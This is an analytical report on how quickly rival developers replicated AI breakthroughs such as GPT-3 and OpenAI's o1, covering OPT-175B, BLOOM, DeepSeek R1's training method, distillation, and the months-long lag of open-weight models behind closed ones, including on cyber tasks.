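| Most plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 51.8% | 50.5% | 53.5% | 59.2% |
| Harder school science questions (ARC Challenge) | 34.0% | 33.4% | 38.0% | 43.5% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 17.0% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 40.9% |
| Average of 16 language tests | 45.0% | 46.8% | 48.1% | 51.9% |

The average leaves out one test for which Black and colleagues have no GPT-J or GPT-NeoX score. GPT-J did about as well as Curie, which was roughly the same size. Most of the gap between their averages comes from one test with about a hundred questions, and without it the gap is 0.6 percentage points. GPT-NeoX-20B did better than Curie, but its average was only about a quarter of the way from Curie's to Davinci's. Of the four tests in the table, the gap is largest on general knowledge, presumably because a larger model can store more facts.

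Results on arithmetic were more mixed. GPT-NeoX-20B beat Davinci at subtracting two-digit numbers (68% against 58%) but was far worse at adding three-digit numbers (10% against 34%). Black and colleagues suspect that the equations in the Pile helped their models with arithmetic.

EleutherAI had therefore replicated a small version of GPT-3, but not the one that had impressed people. OpenAI's May 2020 paper also covered the smaller versions, so GPT-J came just over 12 months after the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Volunteers with borrowed chips matched that version in less time than Google took to train PaLM, although PaLM was a much larger project.

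### OPT-175B, the explicit replication

Meta was the first to complete a replication at full size. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, intended to roughly match the GPT-3 models in size and performance. Meta's researchers largely copied OpenAI's design and training settings. They combined existing text collections, including part of the Pile and a large archive of Reddit discussions. Removing duplicates left about 180 billion tokens. The training schedule covered 300 billion, as GPT-3's had, so the model must have trained on much of the text more than once.

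Meta published OPT-175B 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, but it spent only a small part of that time on the project. Cottier estimates that Meta took 78 days to get from the start of the project to a trained model, then published the paper about four months later. This implies that the project started in about October 2021, nearly 17 months after GPT-3 appeared. The training data supports this date, since it includes news articles up to 28 September 2021. Training finished about 19 months after GPT-3 appeared.

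A shortage of chips can't easily explain Meta's late start, since it had already trained a sparse model with 1.1 trillion parameters and dense models with up to 13 billion in 2021. Like Google, it was working on large language models without trying to rebuild GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues say they wanted to let researchers study such a model, because the companies that had them offered at most a paid interface. That reason became stronger as more companies built these models and kept them closed.

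### Two months of restarts

The OPT team published its daily logbook with the paper. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a later family of open models, cites the logbook as a rare case of developers releasing a complete record of their training problems.

Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate that training also restarted automatically over 70 times, so the run stopped almost twice a day on average. For each manual restart, the team paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and continued from the last saved copy of the model. Cottier puts the training time itself at 33 days, so the interruptions seem to have nearly doubled the length of the run.

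Even when the hardware was working, the model's error sometimes shot up. The team would then restart from an earlier saved copy with a lower learning rate. At one point they switched to a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. They also installed a newer version of Megatron partway through, which made training faster and more stable.

Few earlier papers had described this kind of work, so even a team that had read everything OpenAI published would have had to learn it by experience. After OPT, BLOOM's developers also had GPUs fail every week. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week while training a later 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs. A single failed GPU meant restarting the whole job, so the developers kept four spare servers ready.

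### BLOOM and GLM-130B

Meta let anyone download the OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for access to the largest, OPT-175B, so it was not fully open-weight. Cottier estimates that about 1,000 people (90% interval 200 to 3,000) could have qualified. BLOOM, a model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download, was released in July 2022, just over 25 months after the GPT-3 paper.

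*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes BigScience, a project started by the company Hugging Face and language researchers in France. It began when French state agencies awarded it time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer, a grant Cottier values at about $3.4 million. Over 1,200 people from 38 countries eventually registered, and hundreds of them contributed to the model or its data. Training took around three and a half months.

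Le Scao and colleagues wanted BLOOM to serve people whose languages most large models neglected, not to copy GPT-3, so they trained it on ROOTS, a collection of 498 datasets in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. This probably lowered its scores in English, since less of the training text was in English. BLOOM's licence let anyone use the weights but banned certain harmful uses.

Researchers at Tsinghua University built GLM-130B, which was smaller than GPT-3 but used about as much training compute. They announced that the weights were publicly available, but when Cottier checked in October 2022, people had to fill in an application form much like Meta's to get them.

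### How well the open models matched GPT-3

OPT-175B averaged about 2% below GPT-3 on 14 benchmarks, which was close enough to meet Cottier's threshold for a replication. Zhang and colleagues left two other benchmarks out of the averages because one seemed to favour GPT-3 unfairly and the other seemed to favour OPT. OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks when given no worked examples, but its average fell further behind when examples were provided. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce one of GPT-3's published scores even when they tested OpenAI's model through its paid interface, so some of the differences may come from how the two teams ran the tests.

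People who used both GPT-3 and OPT often found OPT much worse than its scores suggested. Zhang and colleagues report that it handled direct instructions badly and easily got stuck repeating itself. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall, and told a commenter that, given this evidence, OPT would probably not have counted as a successful replication.

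Part of the disappointment may have come from comparing OPT with newer models than the 2020 GPT-3 that Meta was trying to match. By 2022 OpenAI had improved the GPT-3 models it sold, partly by training them to follow instructions. The benchmark comparison was fairer in this respect because it used mainly the 2020 results.

Stanford University's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), first published in November 2022, tested all four models under the same conditions. OPT-175B ranked slightly above the original GPT-3 in overall accuracy, while GLM-130B and BLOOM ranked below it. But GPT-3 did much better than the other three on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing would score 25%. On the subjects that HELM used, GPT-3 answered about 42% correctly, compared with 34% for GLM-130B, 32% for OPT-175B and 30% for BLOOM.

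In its developers' own tests, GLM-130B had beaten GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU, four on LAMBADA and nine on a selection of BIG-bench tasks. Cottier thought the developers had probably picked favourable tests, but still guessed that GLM-130B was better overall. HELM's results make that less likely, although the model may have scored lower there because the prompts did not suit its unusual design.

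The 23-month lag therefore holds only if replication is judged by average benchmark scores. None of the three was a full replacement by the end of 2022 for someone who needed a model with as much knowledge as GPT-3.

### Why the cost fell

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities compares the resources that OpenAI and Meta used, with 90% intervals for the computing costs:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
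| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
| Computing for the whole project | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The final run became about seven times cheaper, mostly because the chips were faster and were used more efficiently. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion operations a second, compared with 125 trillion for a V100. No training run reaches the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. OpenAI reportedly got 21% of the V100's top speed and Meta 47% of the A100's. Each of Meta's GPUs therefore did about 147 trillion useful operations a second, 5.6 times as many as the roughly 26 trillion done by each of OpenAI's. Cloud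 companies charged similar prices for the two chips by 2022, so this alone would cut the cost from $12 million to about $2.1 million.

The A100's larger memory also helped. The version Meta used had 80 gigabytes, compared with the V100's 32, so the model fitted on fewer than half as many chips. Software had improved too. In April 2021 Megatron-LM's developers showed how to combine the three kinds of parallelism on thousands of GPUs and published the code, which Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used. It is hard to say how much each improvement saved, partly because, as Cottier points out, developers may not all measure chip efficiency in the same way.

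The estimates for whole projects are much less certain. Cottier assumed that a project needs about three times as much computing as its final run (range two to five), based on one expert's opinion and a personal guess. The fall from $49 million to $6 million therefore mostly reflects the cheaper final run and isn't separate evidence. Zhang and colleagues at Meta give a lower figure, estimating that counting tests, smaller models and downtime would roughly double the cost of training OPT-175B, which would bring it to about $3.4 million. EleutherAI spent only a third of its computing time on preliminary work, though Biderman told Cottier that the team already had experience with smaller models and had probably been a bit lucky.

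By the time OPT appeared, there was a cheaper way to match GPT-3. Cottier used the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of March 2022 to calculate that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would have the same predicted loss as GPT-3 with a third of the compute. The final training run would cost about $290,000 (90% interval $120,000 to $780,000) for a developer with its own hardware, or $960,000 ($380,000 to $2.6 million) at ordinary cloud prices. Meta could not use this method because it had finished training OPT before the Chinchilla paper came out.

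GPT-NeoX-20B had more parameters than this recipe needs, but only 40% as much training text. A group like EleutherAI could in principle have matched GPT-3 soon after March 2022 if it had found enough additional text. The formula predicts only average loss, though, so a small model might still have learned fewer facts than GPT-3, as GPT-NeoX-20B had.

### Missing code and missing data

Collecting GPT-3's raw text would have cost about $660,000 by Cottier's estimate, with a 90% interval of $270,000 to $1.3 million. The $49 million computing estimate is about 74 times as much. For OPT-175B, computing would have cost only nine times as much as collecting the text, but Meta did not have to pay the full collection cost because it used text others had already collected.

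OpenAI published neither its training code nor its dataset. Cottier estimates how much time this cost the two groups that tried to replicate GPT-3:

| What was missing | Delay to GPT-NeoX-20B | Delay to OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Two months (one to six months) | Two weeks (one to six weeks) |
| A large dataset and the code to prepare it | Four weeks (one to ten weeks) | No estimate |

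The missing code delayed EleutherAI more because it had fewer experienced engineers, most of whom worked on the model only part-time. The group started its GPT-NeoX code in December 2020 and worked on it for over a year. It could build on Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft, although Black found both frustrating to extend. OpenAI did publish its settings, and Cottier thinks these shortened the project by about two weeks (with an interval of zero to six weeks).

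These estimates are educated guesses, but even the upper ends of the intervals for code and data add up to little more than eight months. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B more than 20 months after the GPT-3 paper, and the model was still much smaller than GPT-3. The missing code explains only two weeks of Meta's 23-month lag.

Cottier concludes that the biggest obstacle to building models like GPT-3 was getting enough computing power, followed by finding people with the right skills. This fits EleutherAI well but Meta less so, because $1.7 million was a small sum for Meta and it took only 78 days once it had decided to go ahead.

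### Whether EleutherAI could have trained a full-sized model

Cottier treats GPT-NeoX as a failed attempt to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI's side replies that the group could have trained a full-sized model and that not doing so was partly a choice. If so, GPT-NeoX's failure to match GPT-3 is weaker evidence that the task was beyond a volunteer group.

Black told Cottier that computing power had become the bottleneck, and that EleutherAI could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. After reading Cottier's doubts, Black put the chance at 40% to 50%.

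EleutherAI's hardware alone would have made it difficult to train a model the size of GPT-3. At the speed EleutherAI achieved, its 96 GPUs would have needed about 325 uninterrupted days to do as much arithmetic as OpenAI did for GPT-3. With as many GPUs as Meta had, the same work would have taken about a month, but so many machines would also have meant far more failures. Nobody on the EleutherAI team had trained a model anywhere near GPT-3's size.

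There were also good reasons to stop at 20 billion parameters. Black and colleagues wanted outside researchers to be able to run the model, and GPT-NeoX-20B needed only two high-end gaming cards or one professional card. A 175-billion-parameter model takes up about 350 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so running it would have required a server that few of those researchers had. BigScience was already preparing an open model the size of GPT-3, and at least four of GPT-NeoX-20B's creators, including Biderman, also contributed to that model, BLOOM.

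Most likely, EleutherAI had too few GPUs to replicate GPT-3 in 2021 and then had less reason to keep looking for more. Its members were probably skilled enough to make a serious attempt, but they couldn't find out without a sponsor willing to provide hundreds more GPUs.

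## Reasoning models and the lag of open-weight models since 2024

OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and training settings, so other developers knew roughly what to build. But they had to work out for themselves the method behind o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI previewed on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and can notice a mistake and try something else as it does so. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, while OpenAI's ordinary model, GPT-4o, solved 12%.

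OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from a score for each one. It also showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and when the model spent longer on each question. But it withheld the algorithm, the training problems and the model's size, and it showed users only a summary of the model's intermediate steps.

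Other companies followed o1 with their own reasoning models within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek put a preview of one online on 20 November 2024, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview eight days later. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the method. These companies had a head start. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on using more computation for each answer. DeepSeek had published the algorithm it later used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1.

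### Rewards for checkable answers

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model the company had released in December 2024. V3 is a sparse model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

During the reinforcement learning, the model receives a problem with a checkable answer and writes a group of solutions, typically 16. In mathematics, a program compares each final answer with the correct one. In coding, it runs the model's code on test cases. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer.) The algorithm, called GRPO, then compares each reward r with the others in the group:

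A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four of the 16 solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Older algorithms trained a second network to predict how well an attempt would turn out, much like AlphaGo's value network. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

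This training method does not require examples of reasoning. Solutions that included checking and second attempts were presumably right more often, so training made them more common. DeepSeek first applied the method directly to V3 and called the result R1-Zero. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The solutions were hard to read, though, and sometimes switched between languages.

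To fix this, DeepSeek trained V3 on a few thousand readable solutions before the reinforcement learning. It then had the improved model write about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and retrained V3 on all of them. A second round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

If all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve hard problems some of the time.

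### How closely R1 matched o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad qualifying problems (AIME 2024) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| Share of human contestants beaten at programming (Codeforces) | 96.6% | 96.3% |

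R1 was about equal to o1 in mathematics and programming and somewhat worse in science. The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had difficulty using o1 from mainland China.

R1 came out 46 days after the full o1 and 130 days after the preview. The better measure of the replication lag is 130 days, or just over four months, because the preview was the original result. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also finds a lag of 130 days, using an index that combines many tests. Cloutier and colleagues find a lag of 8.5 months, about twice as long. On their tests, which included obscure expert-level questions, the January version of R1 was 12.1 points behind OpenAI's model, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an update in May 2025.

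Companies with far more computing power than DeepSeek were no faster to catch up with OpenAI's o1. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its October 2025 scores were 140.6 for o1, 139.6 for the May version of R1, 139.1 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 140.0 for xAI's Grok-3 mini. Anthropic and xAI announced those models in February 2025, a month after R1 first appeared. xAI had trained its larger Grok 3 model with nearly 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for R1.

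### The cost of the reasoning stage

DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million GPU-hours (about 318 GPU-years) to train V3, which cost $5.6 million at its assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek also disclosed the cost of turning V3 into R1, which was 147,000 GPU-hours (17 GPU-years), or $294,000. The reasoning stage cost about a nineteenth as much as the base model.

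Epoch AI's estimates imply that the reasoning stage took a larger share of the computing power, about 15%. They put the base model, V3, at about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1, including V3, at 4.0 × 10²⁴.

None of these figures includes failed runs or earlier experiments, which can cost more than the final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. The $294,000 is therefore roughly what the stage would cost a group that already had a model like V3 and knew which settings to use. Few groups had such a model of their own in January 2025, but DeepSeek then made V3 and R1 free to download.

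OpenAI has never published o1's training compute. Epoch AI guesses that it was 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the figure for R1. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that o1's reasoning stage also used fairly little compute.

### Two small replications of R1

Four days after R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, announced TinyZero. They applied the R1-Zero method to a 3-billion-parameter model and an arithmetic game called Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For less than $30 of computing, the model learned to check its attempts and try other combinations. A model with 0.5 billion parameters only guessed. TinyZero reproduced the behaviour DeepSeek had described, but only on one simple game.

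A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University attempted a harder replication in *DAPO* (2025). DeepSeek had also applied its reinforcement learning to Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and reported an AIME score of 47%. Using GRPO on the same base model, the team got only 30%. After several changes to the algorithm, the score reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. The last change, which raised the score from 42% to 50%, was to discard problems on which the model's solutions were all right or all wrong, since the model could learn nothing from them, and to draw new ones until the batch was full.

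The DAPO team published its results, code and data in March 2025, two months after R1. Its first attempt shows that the R1 paper, like DeepMind's Go papers, left out important details. Neither project rebuilt R1 at full size.

### How a score becomes a number of months

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models in general lag behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year, in research led by Cottier. According to TIME, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4 when it was released in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4.

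Raschka puts the same model, Llama 3.1, only 71 days behind, counting from the release of the first closed model to reach Llama's score. The 16-month figure is the time Meta needed to match GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and Llama 3.1 was already better than the original GPT-4 when it was released. The 16-month figure is the one to compare with the lags for AlexNet and GPT-3. On the day of release, Raschka's lag can't be longer than this kind, and it is often much shorter, because a follower usually aims to beat an older model, not just equal it.

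Epoch AI's later estimates also measure the lag backwards from the open model. Its researchers plot the best closed score and the best open score over time as two rising lines. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in ECI points, and the horizontal distance is the lag in months. In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged the lag over all the scores that both lines had reached since January 2023. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, which Epoch AI reported as about three months. The gap had occasionally closed. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

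In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months since January, using a slightly different calculation. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Comparing the scores alone, without considering whether the difference was significant, would put Kimi K2.6 at least five months behind on its release.

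The scores are uncertain, however, and a difference of two points is small. Epoch AI therefore repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. This rule is generous, since a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

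The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag had grown, because the method had changed and the interval around the October estimate easily includes four months.

In the latest figures, from 3 December 2026, Raschka reports that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so an average over every day, like Epoch AI's from May, will be longer than an average over release days alone.

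The gap in capability can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. The highest ECI score among closed models rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159 in April 2026, about one point a month. By November, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, it had reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), a rise of more than two points a month. A three-month lag in late 2026 therefore meant trailing by about twice as many points as a year earlier.

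### Private tests and unreleased models

Open-weight models look weaker on tests that their developers cannot study in advance. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, they were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. These figures are based on how long after the first closed model the first open one reached each score level on a benchmark, with levels usually five percentage points apart.

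The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. They can do this without cheating, for example by building many training exercises that resemble a well-known benchmark. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) assumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals because they want to appear close behind. But Lambert thinks this doesn't fully explain their results, since the models are strong and do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests.

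Private benchmarks may also overstate how far open models lag. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised its models' scores. Still, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result in April 2026, when it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier.

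It is also unclear whether open models are catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and find that open models matched the first leading closed model of each period in about half the time it took in the period before. In the latest period, Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. On the 17 benchmarks, however, the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since, on both public and private tests. A trend across only three periods depends heavily on which models and tests represent each one. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

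All these comparisons leave out models that only their developers can use. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag is probably too short because closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Counting from the end of training would lengthen Llama 3.1's lag from 16 months to about 23, though Meta must also have had its model for some time before releasing it.

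### The lag in cyber capabilities

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released in June.

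On 70 short tasks, such as analysing a program or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested whether models could carry out long attacks on simulated networks without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, ending level with Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks.

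GLM-5.2 shows how much a lag depends on the test. On a general index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched it with a closed model that was only 3.4 months older:

| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched or beat | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index of public benchmarks | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
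| Coding, research and office tasks for agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |

The two longest lags are for tasks that require the model to work through many steps by itself. General indexes that give more weight to short questions will tend to show shorter lags.

AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match a large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu AI's next model, GLM-5.3, could also build complete working attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, but Epoch AI's own experiments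 support the finding. GLM-5.3 used published security fixes to build attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, but it failed against Chrome.

GLM-5.3 can build working attacks, but it is not as good as Mythos Preview. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI for cyber tests to place GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The longer lag also appears outside cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

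### Catching up through distillation

Distillation helped the volunteers behind Leela Zero, and it can do much more for a language model. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs to be able to query the stronger model, but doesn't need its weights, its training method or a comparable number of chips.

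DeepSeek demonstrated this with R1. It trained several smaller models on the 800,000 examples that it had prepared for R1, without any reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the same base model. Smaller models retained less:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
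| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of text. At six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that text once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute used for R1. But the distilled model also needs a base model, which takes far more compute to train. Epoch AI lists 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and nearly all of that must have gone into the base. Distillation therefore saved the follower most of the reasoning training but none of the base training. Because the base model was free to download,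 a group with very little hardware could still build on both kinds of training, which other companies had paid for.

Closed developers object when rivals use their models this way. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its methods. If the answers were about 5,000 tokens each, like the examples DeepSeek used, they would total half a billion tokens, an eighth of the text needed to distil R1. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

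There is little evidence on how much distillation helps a follower. Epoch AI compared the distilled Qwen models with models that had reached the same scores through more basic training. Distillation seemed to cut the compute needed by a factor of more than a hundred on mathematics, but only by a factor of several on graduate-level science. Because the savings differ so much between the two tests, they are weak evidence about general ability. Across broader sets of tests, Epoch AI's examples suggest savings of a factor of several. The open model Olmo 3, for instance, outperformed similar-sized rivals with a sixth as many training tokens, though distillation was only part of its training.

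A saving of that size would not make up for the difference in resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Distilled models also tend to do worse at recalling facts, and a follower can't distil an unreleased model.

Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning. To become good at long tasks, a model needs to train in environments, which are simulated workplaces where a program can check whether it has succeeded. Lambert argues that people who focus on distillation overlook these environments. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new ones, and followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount.

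## What the lags show about who held the resources

In each of the five cases, at least one well-resourced follower matched the breakthrough within about nine months. Groups with less computing power were sometimes as fast and sometimes took more than two years. All lags in the table start from the announcement.

| Breakthrough | Resource used | Who held it | Lag for well-resourced followers | Lag for others | Likely bottleneck |
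|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.2 million labelled photographs; about 0.15 GPU-years | Anyone with a few gaming cards | About 7 months or less (Google) | At most 13 months (universities and a lone consultant) | Experience in training networks |
| AlphaGo | Records of human games; about 4 GPU-years, plus self-play | Large technology companies, and perhaps small groups with a sponsor | 9 months (Tencent) | Just under 10 months (DeepZenGo) | Getting many parts to work together |
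| AlphaGo Zero | No human games; self-play on perhaps 1,500 TPUs | A few large companies | 6 months (Facebook) | About 16 months (KataGo, and Leela Zero's volunteers at the latest) | Computing power for self-play |
| GPT-3 | Web text; 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Text: almost anyone. Computing power: large companies and well-funded start-ups | 7 months (DeepMind) to 19 (Meta) | No clear match in two years; BLOOM, equally large but weaker, took 25 months | Conviction for large companies, computing power for everyone else |
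| o1 | A strong base model and problems with checkable answers | Companies that had trained such a model | 4 months (DeepSeek) to 5 (Anthropic and xAI) | No full-size replication, but anyone could download R1 after 4 months | The unpublished method and the base model |

The lags are measured to different standards. The AlphaGo lags end with a single win against a top professional, and KataGo's ends at only roughly superhuman play.

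### Why the first match is weak evidence

When one rival matches a breakthrough within a few months, the short lag shows that one other group had the necessary chips and data, but not that these were easy to find or that many groups had them.

AlexNet, AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 were each first matched within about seven months, though they required very different resources. AlexNet took 0.15 GPU-years on gaming cards. GPT-3 took about 380 GPU-years on much faster chips, based on the speed OpenAI reportedly got from them.

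Suppose n groups hold the resources, and each independently takes m months on average, with the same chance of succeeding in any month. The first match then comes after m/n months on average. We would therefore expect a first match at seven months from either one group that averages seven months or ten groups that average 70 months each.

The number of groups that catch up is more informative. Over 23 months, the single group in this example can produce only one match, while the ten groups would produce about three. In the 23 months before Meta published OPT-175B, six companies or partnerships probably matched GPT-3, so DeepMind was clearly not the only rival with the means to do it. Six is a minimum for the number of groups with the means, since some that could have trained such a model never tried.

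Even the teams whose convolutional networks fell short of AlexNet in 2013 had the photographs and enough hardware to train a network. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams across all the contest's tasks in 2013 and 36 in 2014, when almost all used convolutional networks. So many newcomers could hardly have joined if the hardware had been scarce.

The gap between rich and poor followers was small or non-existent for AlexNet, where Andrew Howard, working alone, had a lower error rate than Microsoft's teams. For AlphaGo Zero, Facebook's program was strong about ten months before KataGo was. For GPT-3 the gap was at least 18 months, and even then BLOOM needed a public supercomputer. By this measure, the resources needed to replicate AlexNet were the most widely held of the three, and those for GPT-3 the least.

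The other two cases are harder to judge. Neither Tencent nor DeepZenGo's developers disclosed how much computing power they used for training, so the gap of less than a month between them may not separate a rich group from a poor one. DeepSeek gave away R1's weights so soon after o1 that poorer groups had little reason to train a rival from scratch.

### Delays that hide resources

A group can have all the resources it needs to replicate a result and still be slow to do it, or never try. Judging by lags alone therefore understates how widely those resources were held.

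Lack of conviction had this effect across a whole field before AlexNet. The ImageNet photographs were available from 2010, and a Swiss laboratory was training convolutional networks on GPUs by 2011. But according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep neural network in the 2010 or 2011 contest. The paper quotes Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of the method, who wrote that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012. Anyone judging by results early that year would have thought the means to build AlexNet did not exist.

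Google, which had plenty of chips but was slow to match GPT-3, is the best example among large companies.

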